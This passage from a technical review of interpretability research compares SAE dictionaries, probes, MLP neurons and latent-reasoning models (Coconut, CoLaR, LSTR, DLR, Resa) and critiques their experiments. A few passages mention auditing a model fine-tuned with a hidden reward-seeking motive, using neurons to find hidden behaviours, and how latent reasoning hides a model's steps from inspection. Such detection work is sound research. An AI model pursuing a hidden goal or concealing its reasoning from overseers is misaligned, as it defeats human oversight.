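Defenders of SAEs can accept every result on detection and still argue that the tests measured the wrong thing. To train a probe, a researcher must already have a property in mind, but someone reading an unfamiliar reasoning trace may not know what to look for. A dictionary provides a list of candidates that nobody had to specify. The researcher can then label examples of a promising candidate and train a dense probe to detect it. On this view, the probe's better detection doesn't count against the dictionary, because the dictionary was used to find the property in the first place.

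Kantamneni and colleagues allow for this argument, since they do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that pursuing more ambitious versions is reasonable, but that this is different from believing current SAEs work well.

The audit of the planted motive tests discovery directly, and SAEs did poorly in it. In earlier experiments with the same motive, investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on a corpus without them. This is more evidence that a dictionary tends to miss what is rare in its training text, and a strong reason to train dictionaries for reasoning models on reasoning traces, as Galichin and colleagues did.

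Dictionaries are also no longer the only tool for discovery. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the audited model's answers, even on unrelated questions, and showed neither in a normal model. But the researchers already knew the model's motive and searched for those two words, which appeared among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". An investigator without that knowledge could easily have missed them.

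Features still have some advantages for searching reasoning traces. They can represent patterns that have no single-word name, they take little enough compute to run at every token, and a verbalizer can't hallucinate them. They can also be useful without being perfect detectors. A doubt feature that misses some doubts because of absorption can still help a researcher find other steps that express doubt. If the researcher then labels every doubtful step in those traces, including the ones the feature missed, a dense probe can learn to detect both kinds.

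## Neurons as units that need no dictionary

Researchers can inspect the neurons in a model's MLP layers without the labels that probes need or the separate training run that dictionaries need, because the model already computes the neurons' activations and each neuron has a fixed position. They largely abandoned neurons because so many respond to apparently unrelated things. In late 2026, several groups argued that giving up on them was a mistake, or at least that the reason for it no longer applies to current models.

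### An index that belongs to the model

The axes of the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes, but the axes of the neurons cannot, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives (1, −1), so the next layer would receive that instead of (1, 0).

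Reordering an MLP's neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes, so neuron 2760 in one model has no special connection to neuron 2760 in a separately trained one. But once a company releases a model, everyone who studies it has the same neurons under the same numbers. Training a second dictionary with a new seed, by contrast, would renumber the features and lose some of them. Fine-tuning also keeps each neuron in place, so a researcher can compare neuron 2760 in a base model with neuron 2760 in the reasoning model made from it, without a crosscoder. They still have to check whether the neuron has the same function in both models.

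Neurons also describe the MLP exactly. If aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and dⱼ is the fixed direction it writes, the MLP's output is

y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

(plus a constant offset in some models). A transcoder's version of this sum has an error term, and this one doesn't.

### Gates and poles

Many current models use SwiGLU neurons, which take two weighted sums of the stream instead of one. One sum, g, is the gate. The other, u, is called the up-projection. The neuron's activation is

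a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, never below about −0.28. Both inputs can be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Gate g | Up-projection u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

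Goodfire's researchers count the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two "poles". At the positive pole, the neuron adds its direction d to the stream, and at the negative pole it subtracts d. (Which pole is positive is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both the up-projection weights and d changes nothing in the output.)

Each pole combines two of the four cases. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, point out that these cases sometimes have quite different functions. A pole could therefore have one clear function when the gate is open and another, much weaker one when it is closed.

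Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It does so when its activation is negative, by subtracting its direction. The neuron's effect on the output looks simple, even though its inputs look confused and an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

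Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes can also reveal its function. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) makes this comparison in 12 language models. "Enrichment" neurons, which detect a direction and add more of it, dominate the early-middle layers. Later layers tend to have more "depletion" neurons, which remove the direction they detect.

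### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Goodfire's first publication is Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026. Cammarata helped make the original case that neurons are polysemantic, but now thinks he and others misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He starts with a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. The V-shape description is better than one that covers only the known examples because it also predicts what should leave the neuron inactive. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a 30 October revision that made the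 claim more modest, saying that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share.

A second classic example was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had assumed the network was storing the feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata found no later neuron that uses that combination of neurons, and says that to his knowledge no one has published another circuit of this kind.

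His strongest evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% of them are when the model is retrained with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated things in the same neuron, these changes should not have helped so much. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where a small version might have one neuron for cars in general, a large one has several for different kinds of car.

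Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron also starts detecting things related to what it originally detected. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is related to the one before, although the first and last have nothing obvious in common.

This is a serious challenge to superposition as an explanation of mixed neurons, but it can't settle whether superposition exists. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron can become polysemantic, so a neuron can be mixed without superposition. Clean neurons would also make superposition in the residual stream more likely, because far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If most of them have a distinct job, their directions cannot all be perpendicular,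 and the stream must represent many concepts along overlapping directions.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

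Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the work but objected that the two numbers behind this rise aren't directly comparable. They describe different models, one counts neurons while the other counts poles, and the standard changed. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 explanations captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main function and still fail that test if its explanation doesn't predict how strongly it responds.

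Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This comparison is closer because the model is the same, and sampling error is only about two percentage points. The standards still differ, though, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from an easier test.

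Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

In his notes, Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions. The percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one accepts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He thinks a single score matters less than why things share a neuron, but he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

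He also argues that neurons often look mixed because the observer has missed something. One neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali also contained "pr" words. This explains that neuron well, but the general method is risky. A person who keeps looking will often find some link between any two things, and the link becomes convincing when it predicts new cases.

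Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability tools and raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SV Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). Shone and Dunlap receive their support from Anthropic's fellowship programme rather than Goodfire, but SV Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Anthropic took part in an earlier Goodfire funding round. These interests don't justify dismissing the findings, but they make replication by people with no stake in the results especially valuable.

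### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire's second publication, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces much of the judgement about meanings with measurements. The model studied is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them at each token.

The researchers first tested whether the model needs most of its neuron activations. At each token and layer, the selected experts contain 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not change the one additional expert that is active at every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

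If the loss was 2.0 beforehand, it rose by 0.058, and the model typically gave the correct token about 6% less probability. This is a small increase for removing so many activations. But the loss is an average, and the increase might not be spread evenly. If it all came from one token in 100, the loss at that token would rise by 5.8, which divides its probability by about 330. A model could do well on ordinary text and still badly predict the few tokens where a reasoning trace changes direction.

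Tigges and colleagues examine reasoning separately, by trying to restore it with "double-negative" activations. The name fits the last row of the table above, where a negative gate and a negative up-projection multiply to give a small positive number. Ranking by strength will usually discard such activations, because a closed gate lets through at most 0.28 times the size of the up-projection. The need to restore reasoning suggests that the average loss understates the damage to it. To show that double-negative activations have a special role, an experiment would need to restore an equal number of other, equally weak activations and find that reasoning recovers less.

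Independent work also suggests that some small negative values matter. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* zeroes only the negative inputs to the non-linear function in a small set of unusual neurons. This made the models much worse at grammar. The same change to a much larger number of ordinary neurons left grammar largely intact, even when the researchers matched the overall damage to the models' predictions. A weak activation may therefore still be important, though perhaps only in a few specialised neurons.

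The sparsity result also depends on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. Among the Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's test. But the number of neurons per token, which matters more than the share to someone who has to read them, grew about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

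*The Expert Strikes Back* finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, especially when the model uses few experts at a time, but Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model. Until someone tests both kinds with the same procedure, the numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are best applied only to mixture-of-experts models.

### Descriptions that make predictions

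Tigges and colleagues find out what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then cluster these small circuits into "modes", each a single computational role. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

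Modes are a better unit than groups of similar texts because they include what the model does with the neuron. But clustering always produces groups, and their number depends on the settings. Random directions are a useful baseline here, and Tigges and colleagues include a set of them in this part of their work. If random directions had equally few and tidy modes, the tidiness would come from the method rather than the neurons.

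AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token, in passages where the neuron is highly active. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
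- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the weakest, because a description that is much too broad can still do better than random text. SAE features did about as well on a similar test by Korznikov and colleagues (0.90), and so did features from a partly random dictionary (0.88). A vague description is much less likely to pass the second test, because the simulated values have to be useful to the rest of the model. The second test covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, so strong activations are a sensible place to start.

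The third test shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, but it cannot reveal other things that also do.

### What changes if neurons are readable

Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (accepted at ICML 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they use neurons to trace circuits. These circuits need no transcoder, so they avoid the error terms that block many paths in attribution graphs. Researchers trained dictionaries partly because neurons seemed unreadable, and accepted unstable numbering and reconstruction error as drawbacks. If these results hold up for reasoning models, dictionaries lose one of their main justifications.

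Practical tests of neurons resemble those of SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where they have the advantage of keeping the same numbering before and after training.

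A neuron with a single function may still be unsuitable for studying reasoning. In their first post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this standard, a neuron would have a single function even if it promoted "Wait" both when the model doubts its arithmetic and when a character stands on a railway platform. A researcher who counted its activations to measure doubt would be misled, just as they would be by a feature that detects the word "Wait".

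Understanding each neuron also doesn't guarantee understanding what many of them do together. Nanda raised this as a safety problem, since a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a harmful plan in combination with others. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons mostly represent related concepts. A decision to backtrack may be spread across just as many neurons, in which case a list of readable neurons would only begin to explain it.

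Neuron j directly adds aⱼ(dⱼ·w) to the residual stream's component along a direction w, such as the one Ward and colleagues found for backtracking. With an activation of 5.28 and dⱼ·w = 0.05, the contribution is 0.26. Adding up the contributions of all the neurons shows how much of the component came from the MLPs. The rest came from the token vectors and attention, which also write to the stream.

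Attention has no neurons of this kind, so a complete list of what every neuron does, like an attribution graph, would not explain why the model went back to the travel time in step 4 of the train problem.

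## Models that reason through sparse or discrete states

Dictionaries, probes and neurons all describe internal states that weren't trained to be readable. A few research groups instead build sparse or discrete states into the model, so that it has to use them while it reasons. Most of this work concerns latent reasoning, in which a model feeds vectors back to itself instead of writing out its steps. Latent reasoning models are harder to inspect than the ones discussed so far because they leave no written trace to start from.

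### Replacing written steps with vectors

An ordinary model converts its last activation into a single token, and that token is the only new input to the next cycle. At the full stop after "12:30", the activation may give high probability to both "Wait" and "So", but only one can be passed on. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which skips the conversion and uses the last activation as the next input vector.

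Coconut first learns from written solutions. Later training stages replace the first step with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. The loss covers only that text, so a vector doesn't have to represent the step it replaced, as long as it helps predict what comes next.

Coconut, built on GPT-2, solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems using six vectors. The same model solved 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with no reasoning. A version with the same staged training but no vectors solved 21.6%, so the vectors help on these problems. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require search, Coconut solved 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. But the version without vectors solved 95.5%, so the staged training seems to explain nearly all of that gain.

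Hao and colleagues could switch the model back to writing text after any vector. In one puzzle, the most likely option after the first vector had a probability of 0.33, but after the second vector the model gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different option. They interpret this as a sign that one vector can hold several options at once, whereas a written step would have named only one. They also applied the model's final matrix to a vector in a word problem and recovered intermediate values of the calculation. Words can therefore still be extracted from a dense vector, but they are an interpretation of it rather than text that the model wrote and then used.

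Later methods tie the vectors more closely to written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut alongside CODI, which aligns the activations at certain steps with those of a model that does write its steps. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, go further with CoLaR, where each vector stands for a fixed number of tokens. If e₁ to e_c are the input vectors of c consecutive tokens in a written solution, the model learns to produce

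z* = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_c) / √c

Dividing the sum by √c, where c is the compression ratio, keeps the vectors at their usual size. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), which has length 1.41, and dividing by √2 brings the length back to 1. Averaging them would give a length of 0.71, which is shorter than the vectors the model usually receives.

Because each state approximates a sum of token vectors, Tan and colleagues could compare it with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. In one problem, 7 spoons cost $21 and the task is to find the price of 5. At a ratio of 2, CoLaR used seven states, and their nearest tokens formed 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. This is encouraging, but it is a single example. A sum also doesn't preserve the order of its parts, and matching a state to known tokens doesn't show what else the state contains.

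### Building the next state from features

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, kept CoLaR's targets but changed how the model produces the next state. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who trained dictionaries on whole passages.) Their method, LSTR, works like this:

1. The model processes the question and the states so far, and its last layer produces an activation h.
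2. A skip path multiplies h by a matrix, which gives a dense vector.
3. A sparse path passes h through the encoder of a transcoder and keeps only the k strongest features.
4. The two results are added, and the sum becomes the next input.

In symbols,

ẑ = W_skip h + W_dec s + b_dec

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (h − μ) + b_enc))

where μ is the average activation. The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. The dictionary has 16 times as many features, or 32,768, and k is 128.

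Suppose the skip path gives (0.6, 0.8) and one feature with direction (0, 1) is active at strength 0.5. The next state is then (0.6, 1.3). This description is exact because the model computes its next state this way, whereas an ordinary dictionary leaves a reconstruction error. But the skip path's output is as hard to read as any other dense vector, so the uninterpreted part is now in the skip path instead of a reconstruction error.

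Wang and colleagues use r for the compression ratio. A written solution of 26 tokens becomes 13 states at r = 2 and six at r = 5. The loss for the states has three parts:

loss = FVU + λ_s × (skip loss) + λ_g × (ghost loss)

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is 1 minus the variance explained, with z* as the target. The ghost loss revives dead features, much as AuxK does. As in CoLaR, the model also learns to predict one randomly chosen token from each group, which keeps the states connected to words.

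The skip loss is the squared error when the skip path has to predict the next state alone:

skip loss = average of ‖W_skip h + b_dec − z*‖²

This seems more likely to push meaningful updates into the dense skip path than to keep them out, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say. The loss is lowest when the skip path predicts as much of the next state as it can, including any result of the reasoning that a matrix can compute from h. The features are left with whatever the skip path can't predict.

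The sparse path is also only a small part of the model. The model runs all its ordinary layers before it produces h, so if it divides 21 by 7, it probably does so in those layers. Attention gives later positions access to the dense activations inside those layers at earlier positions. Reading the features can therefore show part of what one state passes to the next, but not how the model computed it.

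### What sparsity costs in accuracy

The comparison uses GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K with about 385,000 training problems and very terse solutions.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens or states per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 49.4% | 25.6 |
| CoLaR, ratio 2 | 40.1% | 12.7 |
| LSTR, ratio 2 | 40.2% | 13.2 |
| CoLaR, ratio 5 | 26.8% | 5.6 |
| LSTR, ratio 5 | 29.5% | 5.7 |
| Coconut | 23.1% | 6.0 |

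LSTR is therefore about as accurate as CoLaR, a similar dense method. Averaged over four sets of school-level problems, it is 1.6 points ahead at ratio 5 and 0.4 points behind at ratio 2. Giving up written steps lowers accuracy more, by about nine points at ratio 2 and 20 at ratio 5.

That loss is more serious on harder problems. On the MATH competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 35.2% with written steps, 16.5% with CoLaR and 15.9% with LSTR. Even 35.2% is low for this family of models, because the written solutions averaged only 198 tokens. *Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.6% on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version when it writes freely. The 198-token solutions are also far shorter than the traces of several thousand tokens that make reasoning models hard to inspect.

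Researchers can change k after training. Accuracy rises with k and then levels off, while the number of states hardly changes. Wang and colleagues describe this as control over the "semantic resolution" of the reasoning. At the default setting, though, a human reader has to look at about 1,700 strengths (13 states with 128 active features each) to inspect a calculation that takes only 26 tokens to write down.

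To find out what the features represent, the researchers compared them with token vectors. In one solution, features close to "10", "/" and "2" were active in early states and features close to "15" in later ones. Some resemblance to tokens is expected because the targets are sums of token vectors. When the researchers strengthened a feature connected with multiplication, later states changed and the answer became wrong. This shows that the feature can affect the answer, but many other disturbances could also make it wrong. Predicting which wrong answer the model will give would be stronger evidence of what the feature represents. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features correspond to meaningful roles such as arithmetic operations, but the solution they examine in detail covers only a handful of the 32,768 features.

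### Ten features and the whole sparse path

In their main causal experiment, Wang and colleagues found that removing ten features lowered accuracy by up to 16.5 points, while removing a few coordinates from the states of dense models had much smaller effects. They see this as evidence that the features are active parts of the reasoning.

The two removals are not comparable. A state in the dense model has 2,048 coordinates, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to matter much. Ten average coordinates hold about 0.5% of a state's squared length, so setting them to zero moves the state by about 7% of its length. LSTR's features are directions learned because they help predict the next state, and only 128 are active at a time. Removing ten active features could easily change the state more, and in directions that matter more.

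The dense models may also depend less on their states in general. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses of latent reasoning in which the vectors became overly similar and had little effect on the final answer. If that were true of the dense models here, removing almost anything from their states would do little damage, whether or not sparsity is useful.

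A matched test would need learned directions in both models. One could train a transcoder on CoLaR's finished states, choose its ten most influential features on one set of problems by the same rule as for LSTR, and remove them on another set while keeping the reconstruction error. The removed vectors should have the same length relative to the state in both models, and both models should use the same compression ratio. Random vectors of the same length would serve as a control. Measuring how far each model's accuracy falls when all the states are removed would also help. If removing ten features then reduced CoLaR's accuracy as much as LSTR's, the concentration of influence in a few features would be a property of latent reasoning in general, and LSTR would only make it easier to find.

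The paper's masking experiment makes the 16.5 points harder to interpret. Masking the entire sparse path lowers accuracy by only 5.0 points, while masking the skip path lowers it by 39.9. The masked model must be the one with ratio 2, because the other starts at 29.5% and can't lose 39.9 points. It therefore keeps about 35% accuracy without any features and almost none without the skip path. The dense skip path evidently carries most of what the model needs from one state to the next.

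Removing ten features lowers the score by 16.5 points, but removing all of them lowers it by only 5.0. Wang and colleagues do not reconcile the two results or say which compression ratio they used for the ten-feature test, so part of the difference may come from the set-up. Features may also partly cancel one another. Suppose the right next state is (3, 0.2) and the skip path gives (3, 0). One feature adds (0, 2) and another adds (0, −1.8). Removing both leaves an error of only 0.2, but removing only the first changes the state to (3, −1.8), an error of 2. The skip loss makes this explanation more plausible, because it trains the skip path to give a usable state without the features.

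One could test this by removing 1, 10, 50 and all 128 active features in the same model, on the same problems. If cancellation is the reason, accuracy should fall at first and then recover. Whatever the result, the 16.5 points don't measure how much the ten features contribute to the reasoning, since the whole path they belong to contributes much less than that.

The February 2026 version of the paper reports a result more favourable to sparse states. Without the skip path, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.3% at ratio 2 and from 29.5% to 27.5% at ratio 5. According to the table's caption, components were disabled during evaluation, but this is hard to reconcile with the later fall of 39.9 points. These variants probably learned from the start to work without the path. If so, features can carry nearly the whole state when the model has no alternative. Each new state would then be a constant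 plus 128 features, which would be much easier to inspect than the main design's states, with accuracy two to five points lower.

This variant spreads its activity over more features, with a Gini coefficient of 0.71 compared with 0.93 for the full model. The coefficient is 0 if all features are active equally often and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the activity. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher value as specialisation, but the coefficient would be higher still, at 0.996, if the same 128 features were active in every state and therefore did not distinguish one state from another.

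They also removed features at individual steps and found that the removals that made the model fail were mostly in the first 30% of a solution. This could mean that the model commits itself early, or only that an early error has more later steps to affect.

### States from a learned vocabulary

Chang and colleagues avoid dense states between steps by making each state a token from a new vocabulary. They call the method discrete latent reasoning, or DLR. To build the vocabulary, they turn written solutions into images and pass them through a text-recognition model, which compresses each image into a short series of vectors. They then replace each vector h with the nearest of about 10,000 learned code vectors:

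token number = the k for which ‖h + ε − c_k‖ is smallest

Here c_k is code vector k, and ε is a little random noise that tends to make the method use more of the codes. Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6) and there are two codes, (1, 2) and (2, 0). Without noise, the method replaces h with the first code, which is 0.45 away. The model never receives the difference between h and the code, so its later computation can't depend on that difference, whereas a later layer can depend on an SAE's reconstruction error.

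The researchers add the new tokens to a language model's ordinary vocabulary. The model first learns how they relate to text, then learns to write them between a question and its answer, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K-Aug:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens or states per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 83.1% | 119.8 |
| DLR | 62.2% | 6.5 |
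| DLR before reinforcement learning | 47.4% | 6.4 |
| CoLaR | 40.0% | 39.6 |
| Direct answer | 27.4% | 0 |

DLR scores well above CoLaR with far fewer states, though about two-thirds of its lead comes from reinforcement learning. DLR still scores about 21 points below written reasoning. These scores aren't directly comparable to LSTR's, which come from a smaller model without reinforcement learning.

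The main advantage for inspection is that a solution consists of six or seven numbered tokens. A researcher can list them all, count how often a given token, such as 512, appears in different kinds of problem, and replace it with another. As with feature dictionaries, the numbers keep their meanings only within one training run. The model's layers are also still dense, so the tokens show only what passes between steps, much as written words do.

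Chang and colleagues train a decoder to turn the token sequence back into text. In one problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. In the decoded text, he runs "180 miles in a sprint" and then 540 miles. In another example, Eliza becomes Ethan and her overtime pay becomes "extra comic pays". Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic and the answers are right. But 180 is the distance for one session, not one sprint, so the decoder got the meaning of an intermediate value wrong as well as the unit.

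The decoder also learned from many worked solutions, so it might supply a sensible step that the tokens don't contain, as a natural language autoencoder can. The reinforcement learning partly guards against this by rewarding the model when a separate language model can reach the right answer from the question and the decoded text. Without this reward, accuracy on GSM8K-Aug fell from 63.3% to 59.6% in a related model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The reward encourages tokens that decode into useful solutions, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the tokens in the way the decoded text suggests.

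The main experiments don't test this, but discrete tokens make such a test fairly easy. A researcher could take the tokens from a version of the problem with 50-metre sprints and insert them into the original. If the model uses the tokens according to their decoded meanings, its answer should change from 540 to 450. Replacing the tokens one at a time would show which ones store the number.

### An SAE used only during training

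Resa also uses a dictionary to train a reasoning model, but the finished model writes its steps in words. Wang, Asilis and colleagues first train an SAE on the activations of a source model as it reads questions and answers without any reasoning between them. They insert the frozen SAE after one layer of a target model and train small additions to the target's weights so that its predictions with the SAE in place match its predictions without it. After training, they remove the SAE.

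The target model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged 41.2% on six benchmarks. A version trained further with reinforcement learning averaged 48.2%, and Resa averaged 47.3% with about one dollar of training. With the SAE trained on the target model's own activations, the average was 48.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers gave 39.0%.

*Resa* attributes the gain to reasoning abilities that the SAE extracts. Its comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show this, because ordinary fine-tuning uses a different training objective as well as no SAE. Training a model to keep its predictions stable despite a disturbance at one layer might help, whatever the disturbance is. A better control would be a dictionary with random directions and a similar reconstruction error, like the ones Korznikov and colleagues used.

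The researchers also looked for "reasoning features", which they define as features active in a prompt only at the markers for the start and end of thinking. This definition could pick out features that just detect the markers. Layer 18 gave the best model (49.4% accuracy) even though it had no such features. Layer 19 had the most, with five, and gave 47.7%. Across the 26 layers they tried, the correlation between the number of these features and accuracy was about −0.2.

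They acknowledge that the count for a single layer is a poor guide, but argue that the overall pattern matches. They fitted three clusters of layers to each set of numbers and found centres at 4.9, 14.5 and 22.7 for the features and 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0 for accuracy. However, dividing layers 2 to 27 into three equal groups gives centres at about 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2, so two nearly flat distributions would agree this well even if they were unrelated.

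The finished model has ordinary dense activations and no sparse states, so training with an SAE does not by itself make its reasoning easier to inspect. But because the model has learned to make much the same predictions with the SAE in place, putting the SAE back might disturb it less than an SAE normally would. Comparing how much inserting the SAE raises the loss on reasoning traces before and after this training would show whether the dictionary had become a more complete description of that layer.
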